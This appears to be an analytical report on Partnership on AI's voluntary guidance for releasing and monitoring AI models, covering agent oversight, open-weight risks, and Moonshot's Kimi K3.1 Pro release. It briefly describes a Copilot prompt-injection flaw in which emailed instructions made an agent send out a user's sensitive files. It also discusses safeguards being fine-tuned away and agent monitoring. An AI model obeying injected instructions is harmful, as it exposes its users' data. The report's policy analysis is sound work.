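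Critics think voluntary rules are bound to disappoint. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on AI safety policy at Twitter and for the US government, told Hindustan Times in February 2026 that the commitments companies make at summits are "lovely PR" and will last only if the law requires them. Even as the digital rights group Access Now joined PAI, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were a first step and insisted on binding safeguards as well.

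Access Now's resignation letter of October 2020 is therefore less of a reversal than it looks. Access Now wrote that it supported human rights impact assessments and "red lines", and rejected approaches based on ethics or on grading risks. PAI's later guidance makes human rights assessments a baseline practice for frontier models in restricted release, although nothing indicates that the letter was the reason. But the grid is a way of grading risks, and none of the 22 guidelines bans a use of AI outright.

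Terah Lyons replied for PAI that changing an industry takes time and that members had already made some "incremental choices". The examples in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* are weak. Facebook and Microsoft had joined a deepfake detection contest overseen by PAI, which did not require them to change a product, and Lyons would not name the companies that had taken part in PAI's work on fairness. In 2025, PAI set up a standing council of outside experts to advise on the independence and rigour of its work, according to its annual report. The council may well improve the guidance, but it can't make companies follow the guidance.

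A better defence of voluntary practice is that it shows lawmakers which rules work before they make them compulsory. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that airlines adopted safety standards through their own associations before US regulators required them. At the launch, Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, a member of PAI's steering committee, called for urgent regulation of harms already documented, but valued the guidance because it also covers models that don't yet have a specific use that would clearly bring them under regulation.

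The aviation argument depends on laws eventually being passed. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* observes that some governments have turned towards deregulation, and concludes that this makes voluntary efforts essential. Deregulation is a fair reason for companies to act, but also a reason to doubt that their voluntary efforts are preparation for future laws. The same post concedes that few providers document what their models do to society after release. It praises Anthropic for publishing data on how people use Claude at work and Meta for measuring the carbon footprint of AI, but calls them exceptions.

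Srikumar's own statements don't present voluntary rules and law as opposed. At the launch, Srikumar argued for "adaptable, consensus-based frameworks" because nobody yet knew how companies would make money from the models or what effects the models would have. In February 2026 Srikumar moderated a panel in New Delhi on AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether a system deserves trust. Srikumar compared it to a safety inspection by someone other than the builder, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026). But an inspector whom a company invites has no legal authority, unlike the judges in Srikumar's earlier proposals on Indian police requests.

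In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published its latest safety index. Its expert panel judged the major AI companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Tech.co's *Top AI Companies Are Falling Short on Safety* reported that Anthropic came first with only a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Meta was in the lower group. All four had sent staff to PAI's working group, so taking part in the drafting evidently did not guarantee a high grade. However, the panel did not grade companies on PAI's guidelines, without which they might have scored worse.

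In the first version of its guidance, in 2023, PAI proposed a group that would apply the guidance in practice and publish case examples every year, which would have made the guidance easier to check. Named cases, including failures, would be much better evidence of influence than the praise from Meta and Microsoft executives at the launch.

### From models to agents

Srikumar's recent work is about AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software instead of only producing text or images. The grid has a limit when applied to agents because a provider uses it to classify a model once, before release, but the same model might summarise meeting notes for one customer and move money for another.

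Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from September 2025, offers a way to tell such uses apart. Srikumar is the first of its thirteen authors, who include Crootof, Ashurst and employees of OpenAI and Microsoft. They recommend automated systems that watch an agent as it works and either stop it or call a human when something looks wrong. Three things determine how much of this an agent needs:

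- **Stakes.** An agent that handles medical or financial data needs closer watching than one that drafts a CV.
- **Reversibility.** Nobody can unsend an email, and a payment may be gone for good, whereas mistakes in a test environment are easy to undo.
- **Affordances.** An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one with a fixed procedure.

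An agent that sorts a company's incoming email can read confidential messages and perhaps send replies, so it scores high on stakes and low on reversibility, even though the task sounds trivial. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker email instructions to the agent and have it send out a user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything.

Their July 2026 article for Tech Policy Press argues that regulators are relying on monitoring that barely exists. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but a bank that used agents to sign up new clients would struggle to provide it. Recording every step would cost too much, and several companies would each hold part of the record. Automated checks add computing costs, and people must still review what the checks flag. In cybersecurity, analysts face thousands of alerts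 a day, and 71% report burnout. PAI's own research supports the point about records, finding that software frameworks for building agents do not consistently generate the logs companies need.

Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to match monitoring to risk, keeping detailed logs for loan checks and light ones for meeting notes. Over the longer term, they want a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy protections from the start. They propose no penalty for companies that follow neither recommendation.

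They also answer the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do rather than monitor them. They reply that restrictions matter but depend on someone predicting the failures, while monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted. This seems only partly right. A cap on an agent's spending limits the loss from any failure, foreseen or not. Monitoring by risk also requires predictions, because someone has to decide in advance which agents are safe enough to watch lightly. A company that wrongly judges its email agent low-risk would have few logs to consult if files went missing. Hard limits are probably most valuable for the agents a company has decided not to watch closely.

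## Who should reduce the risks of openly released models

Nobody can recall published weights. Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance recommends that providers of frontier models "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have reason to trust their risk management, since nobody has tested such models enough in use. It says open release may become viable later, "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated". For open releases of frontier models, the guidance offers three sentences of advice instead of its usual list of guidelines.

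### The Stanford brief and marginal risk

Two months later, ten researchers, most of them at Stanford University, published a policy brief that described PAI as "recommending against open release for the most capable foundation models". That is accurate for a company that has just finished a frontier model, though it leaves out the word "initially" and the condition under which the advice changes. But the guidance is closer in practice to the Stanford summary than its wording suggests, because PAI did not say which safeguards would be adequate or who would judge them. A company following the advice therefore can't tell when it may release its model openly.

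The main argument of *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* concerns marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reviewed the common fears and found little evidence for most of them. Propagandists have more trouble spreading false stories than writing them. Language models could provide dangerous information about pathogens, but so could Wikipedia, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to act on that information. Fraudulent emails do their damage through attached malware, which browsers and operating systems already try to block. In cybersecurity, the researchers expected open models to help defenders as well as attackers.

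The exception was sexual imagery of children and of adults who had not consented. Open image generators had made this abuse much easier, and the safeguards on closed models worked relatively well. Image generators also need far less computing power to train than the largest language models, so a rule aimed at the biggest models would not cover them. PAI's advice to wait does not cover them either, because its grid classes them as advanced models rather than frontier ones, so their makers may start with an open release.

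Asking about marginal risk is useful because it stops people from blaming open models for things a search engine already allows. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned that weak evidence of risk does not mean there is no risk. Their conclusion was also about the models of 2023 and needs rechecking whenever models improve. The baseline also moves, so if each developer compares its model only with what is already available, every release can look harmless while the total danger grows. AI21 Labs reasoned this way about its text generator in 2019.

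### The 2024 report and its map of actors

On 11 April 2024, PAI and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop on open models. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, took part, along with staff from Microsoft, IBM, the ACLU and the child-safety group Thorn. In the report that followed in July, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang argued that policymakers concentrate on model providers and overlook the other organisations that handle a model before it reaches a user.

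Their map of the value chain starts with the companies that supply computing power and data. Model providers come next, followed by hosting services such as Hugging Face, where people download models. Adapters fine-tune a model, or train it further for some purpose, and application developers build products on it. Social networks and app stores distribute the results to users. The order is approximate, since some models are never fine-tuned and some companies do several of these jobs.

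The report also separates two kinds of harmful behaviour. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone strips out a model's safeguards to commit fraud. Reckless use comes from ignorance or poor judgement, as when a clinic fine-tunes an open model to advise patients and never checks its answers on drug doses. Clear documentation and a warning from the provider might well prevent the clinic's mistake, but they would not stop the fraudster. For misuse, Srikumar and colleagues look beyond the model to public preparedness, such as security protocols at biological laboratories.

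The workshop produced 15 measures. The table gives the actors that Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies* lists as primarily responsible for each.

| Aim | Measure | Primarily responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Providers |
| Prevent | Test for safety and misuse, internally and externally | Providers |
| Prevent | Disclose AI-generated content | Providers, application developers |
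| Prevent | Give guidance and tools to those who build on the model | Providers |
| Prevent | Publish a licence that prohibits harmful uses | Providers |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosts |
| Prevent | Add safeguards for the specific use | Adapters, application developers |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Providers |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Providers |
| Prevent | Add digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Providers |
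| Detect | Monitor misuse and user feedback | Providers, application developers |
| Detect | Set up channels for reporting incidents | Providers, hosts, application developers |
| Respond | Penalise those who break the rules | Hosts, application developers |
| Respond | Plan for incidents and for withdrawing a model | Providers, hosts |
| Respond | Develop and follow standards for transparency reports | Providers, hosts, application developers |

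The model provider has primary responsibility for 12 of the 15 measures, which is a large share for a report about neglected actors. That makes sense because the provider has the only copy of the model before release, and afterwards nobody can reach every copy. It is less clear why adapters have primary responsibility for only one measure, since fine-tuning is the usual way to remove a safeguard. Cloud companies and social networks appear on the map but have no measures of their own.

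### Following one harm along the chain

The report's example is non-consensual intimate imagery. Suppose a man wants a fake nude picture of a former colleague. The model provider could have made this harder by screening sexual material out of the training data. The provider and anyone who adapts the model could also add filters that block such images. If someone has fine-tuned a version of the model to undress people, the hosting service can remove it. The developer of an image app can detect the request and give victims a way to report the images. If the man posts the picture anyway, a social network can limit its spread.

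Each step would stop some people, but the man can avoid several by downloading the specialised version before the host removes it and running it at home. The app developer is then not involved, and the man can switch off the filters. Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring may not be feasible once a model runs on someone's own device. It also notes that hosts enforce their rules through user accounts, which gives them more power over people who upload models than over people who download them.

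The host is therefore most useful early, before many people have the specialised version. PAI suggests that hosts could review a model's documentation before accepting the model, but warns that this would slow developers who update their work constantly and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. GitHub, as a host, had an obvious interest in whether hosts should do such reviews. Bommasani and colleagues also left open whether rules for hosts and social networks would work better than rules for the models themselves.

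### Licences, watermarks and removable safeguards

PAI acknowledges that some of the measures in its report are weak. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce it, and someone has to pay for the lawsuit. Such licences also conflict with the open-source norm against restricting how people use software. PAI worries that they could push users towards models with fewer restrictions, and so reduce investment in the safest ones.

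Watermarks are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. In 2024 they showed promise for images, audio and video, but PAI knew of no robust method for text. A company that runs its own language model can add a watermark as the model writes, but someone using an open model can leave that step out.

Safeguards inside the model are also insecure if a user can train them away. The report encourages research on safeguards that are hard to remove, including "self-destructing" models that stop working when someone tampers with them, but says this research is at an early stage. It also says that nobody has defined the level of risk at which a provider should decide against open release. A provider could therefore carry out all 15 measures, find that its model is dangerous, and still have no agreed standard for deciding whether to release it openly.

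### Is Kimi K3.1 Pro a frontier model?

A release in late 2026 shows how much PAI's categories matter. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and interface on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. PAI's guidance is much older than the model, and this report's interpretation of it is not PAI's or Srikumar's.

PAI's definition of a frontier model requires a significant advance on the state of the art, which Kimi approached but did not pass. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 at launch, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in time. On another of the firm's indexes, the first publicly available closed model to reach Kimi's level had done so 64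 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind, although companies may have reached its level earlier with models they kept private.

Kimi does not count as a frontier model under this criterion. That is an odd result, because a model does not become safer when a competitor overtakes it. The same weights could count as frontier in September and as advanced in November, even though they could still do as much damage.

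Kimi may still count as a frontier model under the condition about taking actions in the real world. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises the model for Kimi Code, a programming tool, and reports a score of 65.7% on a test in which agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Read literally, the 2023 guidance would make Kimi a frontier model for that reason alone, but Moonshot could more easily argue otherwise under the looser checklist of November 2024.

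Partnership on AI's advice depends on whether Kimi is a frontier model or an advanced one. If it is a frontier model, Moonshot should have restricted access at first and opened the weights only after showing that its safeguards worked. If it is an advanced model, Partnership on AI does not object to starting with an open release and provides a checklist based on the measures in the 2024 report.

Moonshot did restrict access at first, for twelve days. But staging requires the second step to depend on what the developer learns from the first, and Moonshot had already announced a deadline for releasing the weights on the first day. This suggests that it did not intend the release to depend on what it learned during the restricted period.

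### What Moonshot removed from the training data

Moonshot noticed that its model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model learns by attempting tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks, a precaution that few developers have described so openly.

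Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

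Removing the material had only a modest effect, probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. It is hard to make a model excellent at repairing code without also making it good at seeing how code breaks. The comparison is still valuable, because few companies publish results for a model both with and without a safeguard. PAI could reasonably ask for this in every safety evaluation.

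### Whether filtering survives fine-tuning

Moonshot's figures describe the model as released, but an open model also has to withstand people who retrain it. Researchers have studied this mostly in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some of them without text on dangerous biological topics. The filtered models knew much less about those topics than the unfiltered ones and performed as well on others. They also withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. *Deep Ignorance* cites the 2024 PAI report for the point that the science of open-model safety is young.

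But the same experiments found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning.

Later papers disagree about how durable data filtering is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most durable safeguard so far. But in its experiments, on models of proteins instead of text, retraining on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models needed more retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) goes further and argues that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is an artefact of how they represented the model mathematically. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*,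 are more hopeful. They filtered out medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also actively suppressed it during training. A small model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover it.

On balance, filtering seems to make misuse harder without preventing it, though researchers still dispute how much harder. It probably protects Kimi less than the models they studied. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training an existing model further and cut material from the later stages, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Filtering is also likely to be less effective against hacking, because an agent looking for flaws in a program usually has the program in front of it, which suits the type of attack that filtering handles worst.

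### What Kimi added to the danger

Moonshot defended the release with a version of the marginal risk argument. At the launch, the company said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It said Kimi would not give attackers anything new because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking.

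But closed models come with filters and monitoring, and their providers can close users' accounts. A fair comparison would set an open model against closed ones as the public can use them. Evaluators often test closed models without these safeguards, for the sensible reason that they want to know what a model can do at its most dangerous. When American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 earlier in 2026, they switched off the safeguards on the American models in the comparison, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. K3 was far behind on that basis, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. But the testers also found that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so an attacker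 choosing between K3 and a closed model that refuses might reasonably have preferred K3.

Moonshot can make a better argument by pointing to another open model. By its own count, V4.1-Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, more than the released Kimi. If that is right, Kimi added fairly little to what attackers could already download. But AI21 made the same argument in 2019, and it would allow the next developer to release a model that scores 85%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported a British government analysis which found that open models had narrowed the gap with closed models in cyber capability during the year.

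Moonshot also argues, as the Stanford brief did in 2023, that open models help defenders, especially organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years. Defenders benefit only if they find and fix the flaws before someone else uses the same model to exploit them. The 64 days in Raschka's comparison give a rough idea of how long defenders can work with a closed model before an equally capable open one is available to everybody. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need much longer. The 2024 report recommends preparing society for misuse, but none of its 15 measures makes anyone responsible for helping defenders like these.
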